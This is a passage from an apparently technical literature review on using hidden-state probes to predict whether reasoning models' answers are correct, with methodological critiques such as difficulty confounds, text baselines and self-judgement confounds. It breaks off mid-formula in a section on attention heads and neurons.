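In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used labels for intermediate answers in place of step labels. Reasoning models, which learn to write a long trace before giving a final answer, often reach an answer, question it and try again. Each of these intermediate answers can be compared with the answer key.

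Zhang and colleagues split each reasoning trace into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at any paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a separate language model, to extract the answer from each chunk and judge whether it was right. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For the sum 467+385, a trace might yield one chunk ending in 842, labelled wrong, and a second ending in 852, labelled right. The probe, a small neural network, took as input the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk. A linear probe often did nearly as well.

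For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.82 on GSM8K (school problems), but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. AUROC tended to be higher for larger models. The best-known figure, above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME competition, comes from only 104 chunks.

These probes transferred between datasets in much the same way as the answer probes. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.63 on logic puzzles, while the one trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on logic puzzles. On AIME, which is much harder than MATH, the MATH probe still ranked answers fairly well (0.76), but its predicted probabilities were badly off. They differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME problems.

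Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the paragraphs before each intermediate answer on MATH. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% just before the end, and it peaked at 79%. They take this as evidence that the hidden states contain information about an answer the model hasn't yet written. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always guessing "right" would do about as well as the probe at its best. But the rise towards the end of the chunk suggests that the probe responds to something in the working and not only to the question.

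Zhang and colleagues tested the probe in practice by using it for early exit. They stopped the model as soon as the probe scored an intermediate answer above a threshold, and took that answer as final. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it was left to finish. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar length.

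They conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether they are right but fail to use it efficiently. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that an outside rule with access to the hidden states can stop sooner than the model does. These models learned by imitating another model's traces, including its repeated checks, so they may keep checking even when the signal is clear. Problem difficulty could also explain the probe's advantage over the fixed rule. The first answer to an easy problem is usually right, so a probe that detected only how easy a problem was could stop early on easy problems and beat a rule that treats all problems alike.

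Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise other objections in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. The early-exit test cut traces off at 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike and colleagues ran a related 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces exceeded that limit, so the test provides little evidence of how the method handles the longest attempts. MATH was also public before these models were trained, so a probe might partly detect that the model has memorised an answer.

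### Predicting the outcome from the first few words

If a probe detects a particular mistake, its score should improve after the model makes the mistake. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) measured when the outcome becomes predictable. David had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, and trained linear probes on its hidden states after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of reasoning, up to 512.

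After only four tokens, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Four tokens is about enough for "Okay, so I", so the model can hardly have made a mistake by then. The probe must be predicting from the question, much as the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. Part of this prediction reflects the problem's difficulty. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, and the AUROC fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones.

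The length limit makes even these figures hard to interpret. David capped each response at 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at the cap. The model failed about 620 problems in total. If most of the unfinished traces counted as failures, the probe was largely predicting which solutions would exceed the cap.

David also found that the probe seemed to get worse later in the trace, and showed that this was mostly a selection effect. Easy problems finish early, so the remaining traces are increasingly from hard problems, where prediction is less accurate throughout. Within each difficulty group, accuracy was roughly constant.

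Other work finds a signal that appears early in the reasoning and gets stronger as it continues. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 after the first reasoning step, against 0.59 for a classifier that reads only the text, and 0.95 for its main probe. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tracks changes in hidden states across layers and tokens. Its measure of correctness improved steadily as more of the trace became available, and three quarters of the trace was usually almost as good as all of it. The score could improve because mistakes affect the hidden states when they happen, or because a trace that is going badly becomes longer and more hesitant. To tell which, a researcher needs to know where each trace went wrong.

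### The point at which an attempt is lost

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define that point using the continuation value V(t), the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from step t. To estimate V(t), they stop the trace after step t, have the model continue from there several times, and take the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that end in a correct answer. If six of eight rollouts succeed, the estimate is 0.75.

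A low value at one step doesn't prove that the attempt is lost, because the original trace may still recover. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best value available at the current step or any later one:

V*(t) = max{V(t), V(t+1), ..., V(T)}

Here T is the last step. They call the sequence of these values the envelope, and it can only stay level or fall. An attempt counts as lost at the first step where V* is 0.1 or less.

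In one of their example traces, the model sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then works out the consequences. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, the model has to find the larger root of x² − 4x − 12 = 0. The correct answer is 6.

| Step | What the model writes | V | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 | Chooses the quadratic formula | 0.875 | 0.875 |
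| 2 | Abandons it for a confused substitution | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Returns to the formula | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Writes 16 − 48 under the root instead of 16 + 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Concludes that there are no real roots | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts from step 2 failed, but the trace later recovered, so V* stays at 0.5. V* falls to 0 at step 4, the sign error, and remains there, which makes step 4 the fatal step.

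The change in V from one step to the next is the prediction error. The largest drop is at step 2, from 0.875 to 0, not at the sign error. An earlier rule, which picks the step with the lowest value, would also give the wrong result, since step 2 ties with the last two steps and comes first. That rule also did poorly on the real traces, where it picked the fatal step only 12% to 15% of the time.

The definition sorts wrong answers into three types:

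- In a capability gap, V* is at or below 0.1 from the start. The model almost never solves the problem from any point in the trace.
- In a trace with a fatal step, V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through.
- In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end. The answer was wrong, but another continuation could still have been right.

Subhnil and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model made about four attempts at each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems, which gave 144,000 traces per model. The researchers merged paragraphs into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from roughly every second step. About 53% of the larger model's wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% had a fatal step and 9% were near misses.

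These categories can help someone decide what to do about a wrong answer. Trying again is worthwhile for the second and third types but mostly a waste for the first. If a trace has a fatal step, returning to the step before it would take less computation than starting over.

### What a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe in the usual way, to predict whether the final answer would be right. The probe was a transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, far more complex than a linear probe, and it read the hidden states from two layers for every step so far. At the end of the trace, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

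For comparison, Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the answer appeared, and how many sentences there were. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so the probe on hidden states did only 0.03 to 0.04 better. That fell short of the 0.05 lead they had decided, before running the test, to require before counting a probe as using internal information. The difference was still statistically clear, and combining the probe with the text features improved on the text features alone. The hidden states therefore do seem to contain some information that the text features miss, though much less than the probe's score of 0.81 suggests on its own.

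A wrong trace counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 0.5 chance of being right. For the larger model, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of traces with a single fatal step, and 47% of near misses. For the smaller model, the figures were 72%, 71%, and 49%.

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. Only about 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong, and a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below 0.5 when most attempts succeed. But the cutoff doesn't explain the difference between types. The probe was more confident about attempts that were already lost than about ones the model could still have rescued, which is the opposite of what an error detector should show. Given one trace with a fatal step and one near miss, it gave the lost attempt the higher score 76% of the time.

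After controls for length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success, the larger model's traces with a fatal step were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses were. For the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. Traces with a fatal step may be missed more often because the model often continues smoothly to a wrong answer, while a near miss is more likely to contain visible hesitation. The study doesn't test this explanation.

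The order in which a probe ranks lost attempts and near misses depends partly on the probe's design, so the first probe's result doesn't show that the hidden states themselves represent lost attempts as safer. A second probe extracted the opposite order from the same hidden states, giving the lost attempt the higher score only 40% of the time. For wrong traces, its target was the success rate of the rollouts instead of the final result. Subhnil and colleagues think the new target caused the reversal, since a near miss by definition still has a value above 0.1 near its end. They can't be sure, because the two probes also differed in how they were trained and in which steps they could read.

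Separating capability gaps from traces with a fatal step was also difficult. The best classifier used activations from a transcoder, a separate network that re-expresses part of a layer as many features, most of them inactive. For the larger model, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the strongest method that used only the question and the text. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored 0.65, slightly below the text-only method.

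### Finding the fatal step

If the hidden states encoded the fatal step as a mistake, the correctness probe's score should drop there. In the larger model, the score was 3.5 percentage points lower at the fatal step than at other steps, but most of that difference came from the fatal step's position in the trace. Compared with other steps at a similar position, the drop was only half a percentage point, and in the smaller model there was no detectable drop.

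Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes specifically to find the fatal step, and compared them with a rule that looks at nothing but the length of the trace:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps, and f is a fraction fitted on other traces. With f = 0.75, the rule would pick step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. The rule works reasonably well because fatal steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a trace. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal step.

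The rule was correct for 46.9% of the smaller model's traces. A probe that read the complete trace and had trained directly on fatal steps averaged 46.3% in its better configuration, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained to predict rollout success. It was correct for 42.9% of traces, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Looking for the largest drop in a probe's predicted value was even less accurate.

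The probe may be detecting a real signal. Its predictions differed from the length rule's on about a third of traces, and averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hide the rest of it. With eight rollouts, a step with a true success rate of 0.2 will produce no successes about one time in six, so many steps labelled fatal may not be fatal. Two sets of rollouts on the same 815 traces gave different failure types in 84 cases.

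An error in tracking token positions also meant that they read each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. A probe can't detect a mistake that comes after the point it reads, so this could hide the signal they were looking for. The results are strong evidence that these probes don't work, but weaker evidence that the hidden states lack the signal.

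However it is trained, a probe that runs while the model is still writing can at best estimate the chance of recovery, because V* depends on what happens later. At step 2 of the quadratic example, nobody could tell from the text so far whether the trace would return to the formula.

Rollouts remain more dependable. A search for the fatal step that checked the values at an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of it 80% of the time. That figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the fatal step. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each point requires several fresh continuations.

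### A failing trace and a wrong step

The weak results on fatal steps don't rule out a signal for wrong steps, because a step can be wrong without causing the attempt to fail. If the model in the quadratic example nearly always rechecked its arithmetic, most continuations would correct the sign error in step 4. A model can also commit to a valid method that it will never manage to complete, so the continuation value falls to zero even though no line is false. In a capability gap, the value is low from the start, so even a clear error barely lowers it.

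In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first incorrect step by measuring how far the hidden states depart from the path that sound steps usually follow. On datasets with labelled steps, their detector beat methods based on output probabilities, attention and ordinary probes, as long as the training and test data were alike. It worked across models and datasets only in a version that used the labels of the trace it was examining, which would not be available in practice.

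It also matters whether the model's internal state is read before or after it writes the step. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) judge a step from a map of the internal features that contributed to a token. They compared maps made at the end of the previous step with maps made at the end of the step itself, and based on the results, they used the later position for their main experiments.

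Nwadike and colleagues measured both kinds of target in one model. They trained a network with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, using each at most once, to reach a target number. In a miniature version, the numbers might be 2, 3 and 10 and the target number 32. Adding 2 and 3 first is a mistake, because it leaves only 5 and 10, which cannot make 32. The attempt can still succeed if the model goes back, multiplies 3 by 10 and adds 2.

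Nwadike and colleagues labelled each point in a trace by whether the target was still reachable without going back and by whether the final answer would be right. Linear probes could predict both labels, and the AUROC for the final answer rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers then compared the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the two labels. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was highest in the attention heads, at only about 0.5. In this model, then, the signals for being at a dead end and for heading to a wrong answer overlap but are not the same, so a probe trained on final answers would be an unreliable guide to where the model should turn back.

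## What else such a probe could be reading

A probe may predict wrong answers well because it detects task difficulty, surface features of the text or the model's own verdict on its answer. Each explanation requires a different control, and some probes that score well no longer do so when that control is applied.

### Hard tasks

Suppose a model tries two tasks ten times each, and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Giving every attempt at the hard task an error score of 0.9 and every attempt at the easy task 0.1 uses no information about the individual attempts, yet it reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.90. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example.

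Pairing each of the ten wrong attempts with each of the ten right ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the wrong attempt is at the hard task and the right one is at the easy task, so the score orders them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so the score orders them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs compare two attempts at the same task, which tie and count as half. The overall AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, while the within-task AUROC is 0.50 because all of those pairs are ties.

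Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. An AUROC is an average over pairs, so one can split it by whether the two attempts in a pair share a task:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the example, λ is 0.18, AUROC_within is 0.5 and AUROC_between is 81/82, or about 0.988. The sum is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

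In real experiments λ is usually much smaller. If each task has only one attempt, as in David's study of the first few words of reasoning, λ is 0. If every task has the same number of attempts, λ can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, same-task pairs make up at most 0.2% of the total, so even ranking them perfectly would barely change the pooled score.

A probe that reads the end of the prompt, such as the LiveCodeBench probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), gives every answer to the same task the same score. Its within-task AUROC must therefore be exactly 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC is.

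Bulut measured how high a pooled score can get from problem difficulty alone. In a public set of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This crude proxy for difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873, as good as many published probes, without using the text of the problem or the solution. The same method reached 0.917 for a different model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

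Bulut then rebuilt David's early probe on public data that included 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, which allowed a within-task test. The attempts came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong attempts, the same probe's within-task AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-task score stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled score fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens. Bulut thinks the first few hidden states still contain information about the problem, which fades as the model writes.

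A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weak signal about the attempt, so Bulut also trained one after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. This second probe did no better than chance after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem worked well on only three of the 22 problems. Those three accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

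Bulut's preregistered test is weaker evidence. It checked, in two small models, whether 15 summary measures of the first 512 tokens improved on a baseline that used only facts about the problem and which model was answering. On 33 held-out attempts, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval around this gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so a substantial improvement remains possible. A probe on the full hidden state might also do better than summaries such as average uncertainty and the size of changes in the hidden state.

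The rebuilt probe is good evidence against the idea that a model internally represents its failure from the first few words, but weak evidence against later error signals. Many of these attempts run to thousands of tokens, so the decisive mistake often comes after the first 512, and a real error detector limited to those tokens would also score near chance. Zhang and colleagues read the hidden state at intermediate answers, and Bulut predicts that their scores would drop under the same control.

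*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) also reports that clues in the question inflate the measured success of many methods for predicting false answers, and that the model's own contribution is much smaller once these clues are controlled for. Zhou and colleagues studied the certainty of token probabilities instead of hidden states. Across five models, average certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about difficulty was available early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Difficulty is also a confound in agent runs, since agents fail some tasks nearly every time.

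Some signals remain when the task is held fixed. Orgad and colleagues' probe picked out better answers among 30 to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same logic question, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%). A baseline using log-probabilities and facts about the question reached 52%.

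Kirin then looked at where this signal came from. Scoring every answer with a probe that had not trained on its question gave 237 pairs, and in 185 of them the wrong answer reached a conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems to detect that the model is rushing towards a conclusion, which on this task often means a wrong one. That is information about the attempt, but it is closer to detecting haste than to detecting a mistake. It is also unclear whether the result holds in other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% for a sister model on the logic questions, and both intervals include chance.

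Within-task signals also appear in diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order and revise them. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) reports that a probe ranks the wrong cells of a puzzle above the correct ones. The probe therefore can't be recognising only hard puzzles, but it could still be recognising hard cells. To rule that out, the model would have to attempt the same cell many times.

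### The look of the text

Two attempts at the same task still differ in their text. A classifier using only word frequencies in the question and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of Kirin's 73 pairs correctly, no worse than the probe on hidden states, so any haste the probe detected was apparently visible in the words.

Whether a probe outperforms a text classifier can depend on how strong the classifier is. On an earlier set of Kirin's questions, with all answers pooled, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier and 0.770 for DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin trained on the same text. That comparison is unstable, since DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last. Even so, it is a reason for caution about *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where the first-step probe beat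 a text classifier that also used only word frequencies. The first steps of right and wrong attempts didn't differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained, but a classifier that takes account of word order might still find a difference.

Where a researcher cuts the text can reveal the answer to the probe. Kirin's earlier tests used all the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but 56% of the readable responses had already stated the correct conclusion. On GSM8K, the tests cut the text where the correct number first appeared if that came before the marked line, so the length of the text depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict. Token limits can also create false errors. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's GSM8K answers counted as correct, while with a limit of 448, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct.

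Some benchmarks contain clues that a probe could be reading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of these put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt, and on one of the four, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98. On the two datasets where models answered freely, the similarity score and most of the detection methods performed at chance. The exceptions were two supervised probes, one of them Azaria and Mitchell's, which reached about 0.91 on one of these datasets, HaluBench.

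Simple features of the answer can also work better than hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that when models write freely, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on new kinds of question. In the work of Subhnil and colleagues, eleven text features came within 0.04 of the probe's score.

Villuri and colleagues also built a test in which surface features are much less useful. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and half contained one altered detail. A probe scored 0.964 on types of proof it had not seen in training, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.759 and a separate text encoder 0.642. The probe still scored 0.897 on 73 false conclusions that used almost exactly the same words as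 the true ones. The hidden states therefore contain more than word choice here. However, the researchers supplied the conclusions, so these were not the model's own mistakes.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add when a detector already has nearly everything else. Their baseline combined the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated samples. The quantity of interest was the gain:

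gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about computer security. On multiple-choice questions, the gain over the baseline was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, and Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response. On an open-ended task, where an error meant inventing a catalogue number for a type of attack or software weakness, the gain was at most 0.004. The probes alone did better on the open-ended task, but the catalogue number the model had written was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, which left hardly any room for improvement. A tiny gain therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about errors, because the baseline may already be nearly perfect.

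### The verdict the model would give

Even when the task and wording are controlled for, a probe trained to predict correctness from an answer key may instead learn whether the model would endorse its own answer. Models tend to endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe that predicts endorsement will also predict correctness fairly well. It will fail on mistakes the model would defend, where an internal error signal would be most useful.

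Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting cases in which they conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each gave eight answers to maths questions and to questions about film actors. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only the pairs where the model's verdicts were confident. The answers then fell into four groups:

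| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If a model writes that 14 × 14 is 197 and then replies "yes", the answer belongs in group C. Lu read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict, and averaged it over each group to get μA, μB, μC and μD. Two directions follow from these averages:

correctness direction = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

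self-judgement direction = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

The correctness direction compares right and wrong answers that the model judged the same way. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed and rejected answers that are both right or both wrong. Adding the two gives μA − μD, the difference between right answers the model endorses (group A) and wrong answers it rejects (group D). An ordinary probe learns something close to this sum if most of its training examples come from these two groups.

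Lu then tested each direction on groups B and C, where the two labels give opposite rankings. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models.

| Tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting the verdict | Correctness direction, predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same domain | 0.649 to 0.915 | Below 0.5 in seven of eight cases |
| Films after maths, or maths after films | 0.572 to 0.928 | 0.167 to 0.441 |
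| Two other benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA | 0.544 to 0.823 | 0.206 to 0.487 |

A score of 0.167, which is far from random, means that the supposed correctness direction usually ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. A simpler direction, the average state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, also followed the model's verdict in all eight tests between maths and films. Length and log-probability don't explain the pattern, which remained after Lu removed their linear effects.

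The result is a serious warning about probes that transfer well, because the signal that transferred was the model's verdict. But the test is harsh, since groups B and C contain only answers that the model confidently misjudged. The hidden state may contain real but imperfect evidence of a mistake, and the model may base its verdict on that evidence. If so, the evidence must usually have been misleading in these two groups, because the verdicts were wrong. A probe that picked up the same evidence would then score below chance here but still be useful on ordinary answers. Lu's directions are also just differences between averages, and a more flexible probe might separate the two labels better.

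It also matters how a researcher measures self-judgement. In Villuri and colleagues' test, Qwen3-0.6B replied "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, so its answers contained no information about which were valid. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC advantage over the score gap shrank to 0.008. Most of the information the probe found was already in the output probabilities, but comparing the probe only with the model's "yes" answers would have suggested that the model held a great deal of information missing from its output.

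### What the probe learned by itself

A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps only a few hundred labelled errors to train on can fit its training examples by accident. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found in *Grounding Probes* that their probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on new data, even with about 15,000 training examples. Reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting cut the difference to between 0.009 and 0.013.

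Testing a probe on new examples guards against simple memorising only if those examples aren't closely related to the training examples. Kirin found that earlier work on the same model had built several rows from each item and split the rows at random, so the training set contained close relatives of the test examples. Keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the split prevents this.

Another check is to shuffle the labels that mark attempts as right or wrong, then repeat the whole procedure and compare the scores. In one task, Kirin's probes had to pick the best of several answers. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not find the reason. One probe trained on real labels succeeded 40% of the time, which was 12 percentage points above guessing but only 6 above its own shuffled control.

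Shuffling the labels is especially important when a researcher reports the best of many results. Bulut's single-problem probes reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 on the three problems where they worked after four tokens. When Bulut shuffled the labels within each problem, the best of the 22 problems still scored as high as 0.76. The 0.78 is barely above that and could be luck, but 0.92 would be hard to get by luck. Lu's main result passed similar checks with shuffled labels and random directions.

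Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test how easily a probe can learn an arbitrary rule. In their version, each word has the same random label wherever it appears. The equivalent here would be to give each question a fixed random label and test whether a probe can learn those labels from the hidden states. If it can, it has enough capacity to memorize a list of questions, so a good score on familiar questions means little. Villuri and colleagues argue that correctness probes also need a baseline that uses only information available without access to the hidden states.

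Poor probe training can also hide a signal. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset. The studies differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that the first used about 400 training examples and the second used 15,090. A score near chance is weak evidence that the information is missing if the probe was trained on few examples.

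### Another model reading the same text

If a probe detects something available only inside the model that wrote the text, a probe on a different model reading that text should do worse. This comparison also controls for many features of the text that a researcher might not think to list, since both models process the same text. Tan and colleagues' verifier, less than half the size of the model it was checking, performed almost as well as that model's own probe.

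Rathmayr and colleagues built a detector on this basis, a probe that reads the hidden states of an "observer" model while it processes an answer that another model wrote. A single probe worked for answers from six different models, and an observer with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.879. The errors were statements that the supplied documents don't support, so a careful reader can find them by comparing the two texts. The study didn't compare the observer's hidden states with those of the models that wrote the answers, which might have worked even better.

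Villuri and colleagues compared probes on two models in a logic test with planted errors. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, the model under test, scored 0.964, while a probe on Phi-3.5, a larger model from a different family, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions, so using a more capable model helped more than having access to the model under test.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found the same with models they trained to judge answers directly on MMLU, a large set of academic questions. Given a question and Llama3-70B's answer, Qwen2.5-72B predicted more accurately than Llama3-70B itself whether the answer was correct. Qwen knows more of the answers, which probably explains its advantage. When the researchers removed the answer so that this knowledge would help less, the two models were about equally accurate, at 77.6% for Llama and 78.2%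 for Qwen. The researchers trained the models and didn't probe their hidden states, so these experiments may miss internal information that the models had not learned to express.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes on each model's states predicted whether that model, and each of the others, would answer questions correctly. On full test sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage over the other models' states in predicting its success. But the models agreed in being right or wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe that detected whether Llama knew an answer would usually be right about Gemma too.

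Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a model's own states had a small advantage over those of the best outside model. Averaged over layers, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, including when the researchers added a fourth model with 32 billion parameters. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether this particular model recalled the fact. They found no consistent advantage in mathematics.

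Choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because signs in its hidden states that it will succeed now point to the wrong prediction for the other model. This doesn't undermine the main conclusion, since the disadvantage can arise only if hidden states contain some information specific to each model. More importantly, all these probes read only the question. They show that a model's states can contain a little private information about what it knows, but they can't show that it detects a mistake in an answer it has written.

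A model may register an error that an outside reader can also detect, just as a typist may notice a typo that a colleague also spots. But the outside reader's success shows that the probe's score need not come from the model's own assessment, since the text and some knowledge of the subject would be enough to produce it.

### What a result needs to report

Take the sum 467+385 again. To show that a probe detects the slip in one attempt that ends in 842, a researcher would have the model try this and many other sums repeatedly, with enough randomness that it sometimes gets 852. The results should then include:

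1. The within-task AUROC, with the number of sums that had both right and wrong attempts. Its interval should come from resampling sums, because attempts at the same sum aren't independent.
2. Where the probe read the hidden state, whether the text had already stated an answer by then, and how the researcher labelled unfinished attempts.
3. The gain over a strong text classifier trained on the same labels and over the model's own output probabilities, including its probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is right.
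4. Separate scores for wrong answers that the model endorses and right ones that it rejects.
5. The scores from the same procedure with labels shuffled within each sum.
6. The score of a probe on another model of similar ability that reads the same text.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large a gain would count. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a simple version of this rule, treating a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a classifier that reads the question and always guessing the more common outcome. That is a sensible minimum for claims about the model, but claims about a particular attempt also require comparing attempts at the same task.

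That comparison is impossible for some errors. If the model writes 842 every time, there is no right attempt at the same sum to compare it with, so the within-task AUROC excludes that sum. Tan and colleagues studied these self-consistent errors. The best available test is to match such sums with others that look equally hard but that the model gets right, and then see whether the probe still gives the wrong answers higher scores.

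## Attention heads and neurons that check the model's work

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about an error, but not how the information got there. Researchers use component analysis to find the parts of the network that put it there. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can measure its contribution separately, or remove it and see what changes. If the component behind an error signal compares the model's result with the number the user asked for, that is better evidence of outcome-monitoring than a high AUROC, whereas if it only counts carries, the signal is about difficulty.

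Each layer has two main kinds of part. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and its output is a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + ...

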